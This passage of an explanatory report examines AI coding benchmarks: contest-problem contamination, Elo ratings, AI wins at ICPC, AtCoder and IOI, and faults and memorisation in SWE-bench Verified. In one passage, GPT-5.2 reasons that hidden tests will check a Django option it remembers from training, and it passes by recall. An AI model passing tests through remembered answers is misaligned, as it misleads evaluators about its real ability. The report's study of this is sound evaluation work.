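*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) supports the memorisation explanation with more data. GPT-4 did better on Codeforces problems that appeared more often on GitHub if the problems were from before its training cutoff, but the researchers found no such link for later problems. If the link existed only because GitHub users preferred easy problems, it should have continued after the cutoff.

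*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made checking problem dates a standard procedure. It collects contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each came out, so anyone testing a new model can count only the problems released after the model's training cutoff. The 2024 version had 511 problems from a single year. On the LeetCode problems, DeepSeek's model did much worse on those released from September 2023 onwards, and GPT-4o on those from November 2023, its stated cutoff. The drops came at different times, so a general rise in difficulty doesn't explain them well.

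Some models did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench. Most were open models with extra training, and Jain and colleagues suspected that this training had fitted them too closely to HumanEval-style exercises.

Comparing programming languages can also help show whether a model does worse on new problems because it had memorised old ones or because the new ones are harder. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its success rate dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which have much less public code to memorise, it stayed low and stable. Harder new problems should have lowered all four scores, although the OCaml and Haskell scores had less room to fall.

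If a contest problem was published after a model's training data was collected, the model can't have trained on a copy of it. But it may have trained on an earlier problem that is the same in substance and worded differently, and contest writers often reuse techniques. AI Snake Oil argues that memorisation is a matter of degree, because a model that has trained on many similar problems can solve a new one with shallower reasoning than a person would need.

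The cutoff may also be uncertain. Some developers don't publish one, and a model may learn from newer material during later training. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* suggests such training as a reason why GPT-3.5 Turbo's results after its cutoff differed from GPT-4's. A model with internet access can also look up a recent solution. A steady score across the cutoff doesn't prove that the older problems were uncontaminated, because, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) notes, scores on coding tasks sometimes rise after the cutoff.

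Dated problems also become less useful as tests when developers train new models. The newest version of LiveCodeBench, described in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), has more than 1,000 problems from May 2023 to 2025. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.52% in September 2026, but by then all the problems had been public long enough to enter a new model's training data. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, has stopped testing new models on LiveCodeBench because the scores are so close to the maximum.

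### What a contest rating means

The percentage of problems a model solves depends on how hard the problems are, so researchers often give models an Elo rating instead. An Elo rating estimates a contestant's strength from results against rated opponents or problems. The method comes from chess, and Codeforces uses a closely related one. A Codeforces contestant becomes a "grandmaster" at a rating of 2,400 and a "legendary grandmaster" at 3,000.

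Problems have ratings on the same scale. A contestant rated r has this chance of solving a problem rated d:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

When the two ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the contestant's chance of solving the problem is one half. The odds fall tenfold for every 400 points by which the problem's rating exceeds the contestant's. For a model rated 2,116 and a problem rated 3,000, the difference is 884. Dividing by 400 gives 2.21, and 10^2.21 is about 162, so P = 1/(1 + 162) = 1/163, or about 0.6%.

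To rate models, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, submitted their programs to Codeforces and worked out where each model would have finished in past contests. They then looked for the rating r that would make this finishing place the expected one:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Here m is the model's place and rᵢ is the rating of person i. Each term is the chance that person i beats the model. If 100 people all have a rating of 1,500 and the model comes tenth, each term must equal 0.1, which gives the model a rating of about 1,882.

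OpenAI gave GPT-4 a Codeforces rating of 392 in 2023, which placed it among the lowest 5% of contestants. Quan and colleagues later gave o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, a rating of 1,578, higher than nearly 90% of contestants. Almost all the other models they tested ranked in the lowest quarter.

Such ratings depend heavily on the conditions. OpenAI reported 2,719 for o4-mini when the model could run its code and make several attempts. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the same model one attempt and no tools, and it scored 2,116. Another version's rating rose from 1,793 with one attempt to 2,334 with ten. Human contestants can also run code and resubmit, but they are usually penalized for wrong submissions, so neither setting exactly matches human conditions.

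### LiveCodeBench Pro in June 2025

Zheng and colleagues built LiveCodeBench Pro to test reports that models had overtaken the best human contestants. It had 584 problems from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for school students. The team saved each problem during the contest, before solutions appeared online. The table shows the share of problems that each of four models solved in one attempt.

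| Model | Easy (rated up to 2,000) | Medium (2,000 to 3,000) | Hard (above 3,000) | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2,116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1,992 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1,442 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

A person rated 2,116, which is in the top 1.5% of contestants, would also solve almost none of the hard problems, so the scores of zero that attracted attention are less surprising than they look.

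The score on medium problems fits the rating less well. If these problems' ratings were spread evenly between 2,000 and 3,000, the formula would predict that o4-mini-high solves about 19% of them, but it solved 53.5%. Most of the medium problems may have been near the bottom of that range. Another likely reason is that a single rating poorly describes a contestant whose ability varies between types of problem. Zheng and colleagues found that models' ratings varied more between types of problem than people's did.

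Contest medallists labelled each problem by what makes it difficult. Some problems mainly require knowledge. In one, you have two strings of 0s and 1s and must find the fewest digits to change so that the shorter appears inside the longer. The strings can have a million digits, so checking every position separately takes too long. A contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique, can count the mismatches at all positions at once. Models did well on problems like this and on problems that need a long but orderly derivation.

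The models did badly when the solution depended on noticing something new. In one such problem, Alice and Bob take turns painting over pairs of neighbouring red and blue cells, and the program must say who wins. If one player has more cells of their own colour, that player wins. If the numbers are equal, the solver has to work out the results for short rows and notice that they eventually repeat every 34 cells. The program then takes about 20 lines. On several kinds of problem that need such observations, most models' ratings fell below 1,500.

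The medallists also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms but 25 fewer in turning them into code. Zheng and colleagues concluded that models' high ratings came largely from accurate coding and tool use, not from superior reasoning.

That conclusion was reasonable for the models of early 2025, but it was soon out of date. Pan and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 5.9% of the hard problems by August.

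### From medals to first place

OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal at the IOI in 2024. In 2025, its score would have placed it sixth among the 330 human contestants.

At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, which would have won the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have placed it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025). An OpenAI researcher confirmed to the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access.

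The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo are a stronger test because they bring together about a dozen of the world's best contestants. In the heuristic event, contestants compete for the highest score on one open-ended problem that has no perfect solution. An OpenAI model came second in this event in 2025, behind Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the other event, the algorithm event, in which programs must find exact answers efficiently.

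In July 2026, OpenAI's system won both. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people. Psyho guessed that people would still have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score.

The algorithm event lasted seven hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. No human solved problem C or E. The system solved the first three problems easily, but took about three hours and several failed attempts to solve D, and longer to solve E.

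Psyho says the problems in this event required a lot of thought and relatively little code. A year earlier, Zheng and colleagues had found models weakest on a similar kind of problem. Memorised techniques also don't explain the win well, since the human finalists know the standard techniques very well and still couldn't solve two of the problems.

OpenAI sponsored the event, and its system competed in an exhibition match, but AtCoder set the problems and the system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small amount of software that let it use more computing power on each problem. He did not think OpenAI could have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

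The result also shows that LiveCodeBench now reveals little about the best models. On Vals AI's list, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks 52nd with 82.60%, behind the older and much cheaper GPT-5 Mini with 86.61%. Extra computing power accounts for some of the AtCoder system's success, but a ranking that puts GPT-5 Mini ahead clearly does not measure the ability to solve very hard problems.

### How NVIDIA's system beat the IOI winner

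OpenAI has published little about how its winning system worked. NVIDIA has described its own in much more detail in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, so readers can estimate how much of a contest score comes from the original model, from special training and from computing power.

The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent in August, with nearly 400 contestants. The top contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 points out of 600, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 on the same six problems. The gold medal cutoff was 361.12.

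NVIDIA ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public. Like the students, the system had two five-hour sessions, no internet and up to 50 submissions per problem. But it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's high-end chips at once. It was not an official contestant, and nobody from the IOI supervised the run.

NVIDIA's team collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from practice sites. It had other companies' models write step-by-step solutions, then trained its own two models to imitate them. The smaller model's training data included 1.2 million of these solutions. The team then trained that model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when its program passed every test.

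During a contest, the models use a method called GenCorrect. For each problem, a model writes up to 200 programs. Software removes those that don't compile, sorts the rest into ten groups of similar programs and submits one from each group. IOI problems have several parts with separate points, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs may still earn part of the score. The model then receives the scores of the ten submissions and three of the more useful programs, and writes another 200. The process runs for five rounds, which uses up the limit of 50 submissions.

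For the live run, the team had the model write 1,000 programs in the last round instead of 200. The team ran them on 100 test inputs that the model had helped create, and submitted the ten that looked best. In total, the system could write 1,800 programs for each problem.

The next table shows how the score on the 2025 IOI problems rose with each step. The gold line that year was 438.3.

| Stage | Small model (30 billion parameters) | Large model (550 billion parameters) |
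|---|---|---|
| Before contest training, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After imitating written solutions, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | – |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

Contest training more than doubled the small model's score but added only 31 points to the score of the large model, which already reasoned well. GenCorrect added 177 points to the small model's score and 198 to the large one's. Neither model would have reached the gold-medal cutoff with a single attempt at each problem.

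Much of this gain comes from writing many programs and having the official judge identify the good ones. NVIDIA scored 505, about the same as with GenCorrect, by taking the best results from 200 of the large model's programs with no correction between rounds. But that required judging all 200, while GenCorrect stayed within the limit of 50 submissions.

For the live run, the team accepted a less accurate model in order to make more attempts. It stored the model's numbers less precisely, which made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%.

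The margin over Xu was also partly luck. After the contest, NVIDIA ran its standard method five times on the 2026 problems. The scores averaged 521.72, but the lowest, 495.0, would have put the system just behind the human winner.

A model can score highly without special training for contests. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose open model that NVIDIA used as a teacher, scored 66.0% on the 2025 IOI problems in one attempt, more than either of NVIDIA's contest models. OpenAI says it didn't train its systems specifically for each contest. General-purpose models have probably practised on many contest problems too, since these are easy to score automatically, but their developers don't publish how many.

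The small model's contest training carried over to other contests. Its score rose from 16.9% to 51.0% on the 2025 ICPC problems and from 17.6% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench Pro. NVIDIA had removed both sets of problems from the training data. The gain goes beyond shallow generalisation, but all the tests involved the same kind of task. The team did not test whether the model had also become better at fixing bugs in a repository, and it warns that its findings may not apply outside contests.

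### A complete question and an instant judge

The wins of 2026 are strong evidence that AI systems can solve new and very hard problems that are precisely stated and have answers a computer can check. Some software work involves such problems, such as finding a faster way to search a company's data or plan its deliveries, and heuristic contests are based on similar tasks. Sakana AI, whose agent won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, reports that the agent found a better method than the one the organisers had in mind. A firm with such a problem could reasonably take these results as direct evidence that a system would be useful.

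The systems also depend on the judge's feedback. In NVIDIA's tests on the IOI problems, where the judge gives points for each part, the large model's score rose from 344 after the first round of GenCorrect to 502 after the fifth. On the ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program passed, the number of problems solved rose from 9.0 to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving. The team suspects that a pass or fail result gave the model too little information. Engineers often get even less, such as a message from a customer that the monthly report looks wrong.

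Contest problems also remove the work of deciding what to build, so a system can win without asking anyone a question. The problem statement gives the input format, maximum input size and time limit, and expert testers have usually checked it for ambiguities. In a company, two departments may want incompatible things from the same program, and an engineer has to discover this before writing any code.

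A contest solution is a short, new program that nobody will read or change after the contest. It doesn't have to fit into half a million lines of existing code or keep working when a library changes. An engineer might reject the fastest solution because colleagues would find it too hard to maintain, but would earn no points for that decision in a contest. Pan and colleagues write that high contest ratings rarely translate directly into benefits for real software development. They wrote this before the 2026 wins, but those wins came from the same kind of task, so the objection still applies.

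A contest medal may be a sign of other software-engineering skills in a person, but models need to be tested for those skills separately. Some of these tests can also use tasks with known dates, such as recent issues from real repositories, where the model has to navigate code that other people wrote.

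## Why is SWE-bench Verified no longer trusted at the frontier?

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, in which a model has to resolve an issue in a public Python project. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and developers routinely quoted scores on it when they launched leading models. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, saying in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the tests reject some correct solutions and that leading models had seen some of the answers in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

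These two faults push scores in opposite directions, so nobody can tell from a single score whether it is too high or too low.

### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well models could work on their own, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its "copy" option. The hidden test passes only if the function gives a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

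For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting a few other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. It kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and drew the rest at random to reach 500.

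GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise is because Verified has a larger share of quick fixes. But scores also rose among tasks estimated to take a similar amount of time, as we would expect if the reviewers had removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

The reviewers were not necessarily experts in the projects, though they had time to learn the code. An outsider can easily miss that a test depends on one particular design. OpenAI also warned at the time that models had probably trained on the tasks, because the tasks came from public GitHub repositories.

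### Small fixes in famous projects

Florian Brand and Jean-Stanislas Denain reviewed the 500 tasks for Epoch AI and found that most of them are small (*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025). The table shows how long OpenAI's reviewers thought an experienced engineer who knew the code would need, and how many lines the gold patch changes on average.

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Lines changed |
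|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

The estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole table, and Brand and Denain don't know how familiar the engineers were with the code. The fixes are short, however. The gold patches in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) changed about 17 lines on average, compared with 33 in the original SWE-bench.

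The selection favours small tasks because a small, isolated bug is much more likely to come with a new test and a clear description than a redesign that developers debated for months. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as reorganising existing code.

Nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django, compared with 37% in the full SWE-bench. The five largest projects supply over 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest about 8%. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some were 12 years old when Brand and Denain wrote.

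An old bug in a famous project is a very poor choice for a test that models should not have seen. The fix usually stays in later versions of the code, the release notes may describe it, and the discussion around the bug is public. A model can therefore have learned the answer even if its developer removed every copy of the benchmark from its training data.

In 2025, Brand and Denain still thought a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that a model could fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on its own. They were more doubtful that such a model would do as well on the private code most engineers work on.

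### Narrow and wide tests

Brand and Denain also estimated how many of the 500 tasks were faulty. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, and judged 14 to be invalid because the description was unclear or the tests were too strict. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Allowing for similar faults in tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%.

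OpenAI's later audit was larger and found more faults. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

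| Result of the review | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material fault | 40.6% | 56 |

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test can reject a correct solution. In the issue, a user asks for Pylint's tool for drawing diagrams of a program's structure to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed it happened to write a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file loads that function by name, but the issue never mentions the name. A model can produce the diagrams the user wanted and still fail, because the test file stops with an error before it checks any of them. Jimenez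 and colleagues tried to filter such tasks out of the original SWE-bench, but this one got past their filter and OpenAI's three reviewers.

The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, an algebra library. One of its functions finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, the remainder is 0, so x = 0 is always a solution, but the function described in the issue doesn't return it. For example, it misses x = 0 when a = 289 and p = 17, even though 289 is 17 × 17. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description contains only the one about x = 0. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two issues.

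Later work confirms that tests that reject correct fixes are common. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to read each task's description and tests and judge whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write would pass. It flagged a task when both models thought that some correct fixes would fail. On tasks already known to be faulty or good, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%.

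One SWE-bench Verified task is to fix a Django form that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the code to return "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't say what to return. Django already handles other invalid dates by returning whatever the user entered, so a developer who followed that practice would fix the crash but fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks and ran the new tests on 2,186 patches that had failed the original ones. Of these, 61% passed. Some may still be wrong, because looser tests also let more bad code through. When they forced the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The pass rate was much higher on flagged tasks, so many of the patches rejected there were probably correct. Counting every flagged-task patch that passed the looser tests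 as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to the score of each of the top 30 systems.

### Why a score above 84% needs explaining

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited tasks, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied it to the whole benchmark. If that were right, about 297 of the 500 tasks would be faulty and a model could fairly pass only the other 203, or 41%, but the best models were scoring about 81% at the time.

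The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was slightly lower, so models appeared to be approaching a limit set by the benchmark's faults.

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, or about 470 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI had not found faulty, it must also have passed about 52 of the 82 faulty ones. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, according to Agentpedia, a site that summarised Anthropic's figures.

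This doesn't prove that the model remembered the answers. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a very good model may be able to pass some of them. It may guess what a test requires from the project's conventions, as an experienced contributor might. The top 30 systems in Aggarwal and Hu's study solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. If the flagged tasks had all been impossible, no system could have scored more than 76.6%.

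Some incorrect patches also pass, because tests can be too weak as well as too strict. *TestJack* (2026) reports finding tests that expose errors in 61 of 805 passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified (7.6%). Counting these as failures lowers the combined score from 80.5% to 74.4%. Weak and strict tests therefore distort scores by similar amounts in opposite directions. These distortions may partly cancel out in an average over many models, but there is no reason to expect that for any one model.

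The faults matter most for comparisons between the best models. Aggarwal and Hu flagged only 5% of the tasks that at least nine in ten of the top systems solve, but 85% of those that none of them solves. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining points comes from tasks where a correct fix is not enough to pass. A gain of a few points at the top of the ranking may therefore mean that a model is better at engineering, is better at guessing what the tests require, or was trained on more of the answers.

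### Fixes recalled from memory

Evidence of the last of these goes back to *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025), which gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file contained the bug. The models could not see the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from other popular projects, such as pandas and NumPy, the best models did so for a little over half.

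Some issues mention the file, but o3 still named the right file for 70% of the issues that don't. A correct answer also doesn't require memory of the particular bug. Someone who has worked on Django for years could often name the file from a bug report, and that is useful knowledge. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested o3 on newer issues from the same projects. It was right on 59% of these, 17 points below its original score. General familiarity with the projects thus explains much of the result, and the 17-point gap is better evidence that the model had seen the tasks themselves.

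Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, report a larger difference. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file that the fix had changed in 65% of the Verified tasks, but in only 12% of the tasks from another benchmark, BeetleBox. Because the model had to find all the files, this measure puts BeetleBox at a disadvantage if its fixes touch more of them. It is fairer to require only one correct file, and by that measure the model still did clearly better on Verified, with 73% against 43%.

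Liang and colleagues also removed whole functions from the code and asked models to rewrite them without the usual descriptions of how they should work. They measured how much of each answer consisted of five-token sequences that also appeared in the original function. For Claude Opus 4, the figure was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. The gap between the first two figures is harder to explain by general knowledge of projects such as Django, because both figures come from the same projects.

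OpenAI looked for recall in three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave another model, GPT-5, the details of each task, including the gold patch, and up to 15 turns to coax the same details out of the model under test. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions, and people reviewed the strongest cases. Each of the three models reproduced specific details of some fixes or tasks:

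- GPT-5.2 received a task's identification number and part of one sentence, about Django making a database query when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote out the two lines that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received the number and topic of an issue in Astropy, a library for astronomers. It quoted the lines of code that the fix had removed, along with the programmer's comment above them, word for word.
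- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's number. It described a bug in how Django checks usernames and gave the exact change to the pattern that Django uses for the check.

The Astropy case is the most convincing, because nobody could work out the wording of a stranger's comment. A good programmer could work out most of the first fix from the hint, although GPT-5.2 also included the real fix's check for a missing password, which the hint doesn't mention. But OpenAI chose these examples from its strongest cases, and it did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. A model that produces an answer after 15 turns of prompting also may not use it when simply asked to fix a bug.

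A Django task shows that models can use such memories during the test. Its hidden tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added an option of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. It added that the code it had been given was a development version of 4.1 from just before the change, and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A programmer without this knowledge could have given the option another name and failed. GPT-5.2 solved this task and 30 others that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

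In this case, GPT-5.2 needed to remember only one name, which it had probably learned from the release notes, and could write the code for the fix itself. Removing copies of the gold patches from the training data would therefore not have solved the problem. The example also shows why narrow tests and contamination are worse together. A capable model can write its own fix for a fair task, so remembering the original helps little, but a single remembered name can decide whether it passes a narrow one.

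An agent that hasn't memorized a fix may still be able to look it up. A careless setup can leave the fix in the change history of the repository that the agent receives. To prevent such lookups, Epoch AI deletes the history after the date of each issue and blocks internet access. These precautions don't help if the model saw the fix in training.

### Disguising the repository

To find out how much familiarity is worth in points, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the code before the agents saw it. (This is a different Chen from the one who introduced HumanEval.) Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes four kinds of change, none of which affects what the program does:

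1. It rewords the issue.
2. It renames the project's files, functions and other parts. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, may become `LedgerSuite`. The same replacement applies everywhere, so the names still fit together, and names from Python itself or from other libraries stay as they are.
3. It changes the order of functions and classes within the files that the gold patch edits.
4. It rewrites the code around the bug in a different style, without fixing the bug.

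After the renaming, the agent sees only the new names, and the system translates its commands back before running them in the real repository. For the third and fourth changes, the team ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that nothing else had broken. Reviewers also checked 100 examples of each kind of change.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in one attempt, averaged over three differently disguised versions of each task.

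| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Order changed | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

The full disguise lowered success rates by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, Gemini's, was measured on the 300 tasks where the team had found the strongest signs of leaked answers, so it overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. On all 500 tasks, the drops ranged from 6.0 to 11.2 points. For every model tested with each change separately, renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made almost no difference.

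The disguise also roughly doubled the number of steps the agents took, from 46 to about 100 per task for DeepSeek's model and from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini. More than 80% of the extra steps went into finding and reading code, and few into editing or testing it. In the original version of one Django task, an agent went almost straight to the right file, because it recognised the terms in the issue and could link them to the part of Django that holds such code. It finished in 37 steps. In the disguised version, it searched through the whole project and took 217 steps to submit the same fix.

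Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise simply makes any task harder by repeating the experiment with 110 issues that people wrote after GPT-5.4-mini came out. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The researchers conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

The control test is too small to support that conclusion by itself. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. The same loss in the control would be four or five of the 19 tasks it solved, and chance differences between runs could easily hide a change of that size. Those 19 were presumably the easiest of the 110, so the model may have needed less help from the names to solve them. It also took 8% more steps and read 22% more text in the disguised versions, so the disguise caused some extra work even on new tasks. The control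 also covered only one of the four models.

Names also normally carry meaning. Programmers choose a name like `QuerySet` to show that it holds the results of a database query, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounts. An engineer who had never heard of Django would find the renamed code harder to follow. An engineer who knows Django well would also lose the benefit of that knowledge, which employers value and nobody would call cheating. The drop therefore combines at least three things: memory of the particular fixes, familiarity with the projects, and the loss of helpful names. Only the first is contamination in the usual sense.

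The experiment could also miss some cases of recall. A model may recognise a well-known Django bug from its description, despite the new names, and remember how the developers fixed it.

### How much of the score is recall?

The four models kept between 75% and 92% of their original success rates after every familiar name in the repository was changed, even though this removed legitimate help as well as remembered answers. Recall and familiarity clearly raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, but models that could only repeat old fixes would have done far worse in this experiment.

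None of these models comes close to the scores of 94% or 95% that Anthropic has reported, and the results may not carry over to models that do. Stronger models seem to have memorized more. When Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before a bug, Claude Opus 4 reproduced part of the real fix exactly in 31.6% of tasks, compared with 12.1% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But stronger models may also be better at navigating unfamiliar code. DeepSeek's model, which scored highest in the SchrodingerRepo experiment and explored the most, had the smallest drop in score.

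The best evidence about a frontier model comes from Anthropic's own check on Mythos Preview, where it found some signs of memorisation. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then at the end produced the same helper functions as the gold patch. Anthropic had another Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that it was memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent solution would have. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks and rescored the models. Mythos Preview had led the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. A fairly strict filter, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three related benchmarks, reduced its lead by at most 3.5 points on each.

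Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, and notes that the model also improved on internal tests that were never public. But the company is judging its own model, and comparing patches could miss cases like `edit_only`, where the model remembers a name and writes the code itself. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos Preview's results are consistent with it having memorised some of the harder suspicious tasks. Even so, a great deal of recall would have to go undetected to account for the roughly 10 points that remained. OpenAI's claim that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software development therefore seems too strong, at least for a gain this large.

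Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, considers SWE-bench Verified saturated at 93.9% but still useful for models that score lower. A model that rises from 40% to 70% solves 150 more tasks, which is more than all the tasks that OpenAI or Aggarwal and Hu found faulty. But the rise from Mythos Preview's 93.9% to Mythos 5's 95.5% is only eight tasks, and a few remembered names or lucky guesses could account for all of them.

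## Do the tests that replaced it measure software engineering better?

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it advised other developers to use the newer SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice in July. SWE-bench Pro is one of several successors, each meant to fix a particular weakness of SWE-bench Verified, such as small tasks, leaked answers, unfair tests or a focus on bug fixes. Most of the fixes help, but several create a new problem or bring back an old one.

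### Larger changes in less familiar code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Their benchmark, built at Scale AI, leaves out such small edits, and its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Its tasks come from 41 repositories, with a limit on the number from each, so knowing one project well helps a model much less than knowing Django does on SWE-bench Verified.

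To keep the answers out of training data, the team divided the tasks into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public repositories with copyleft licences | Anyone can see the tasks |
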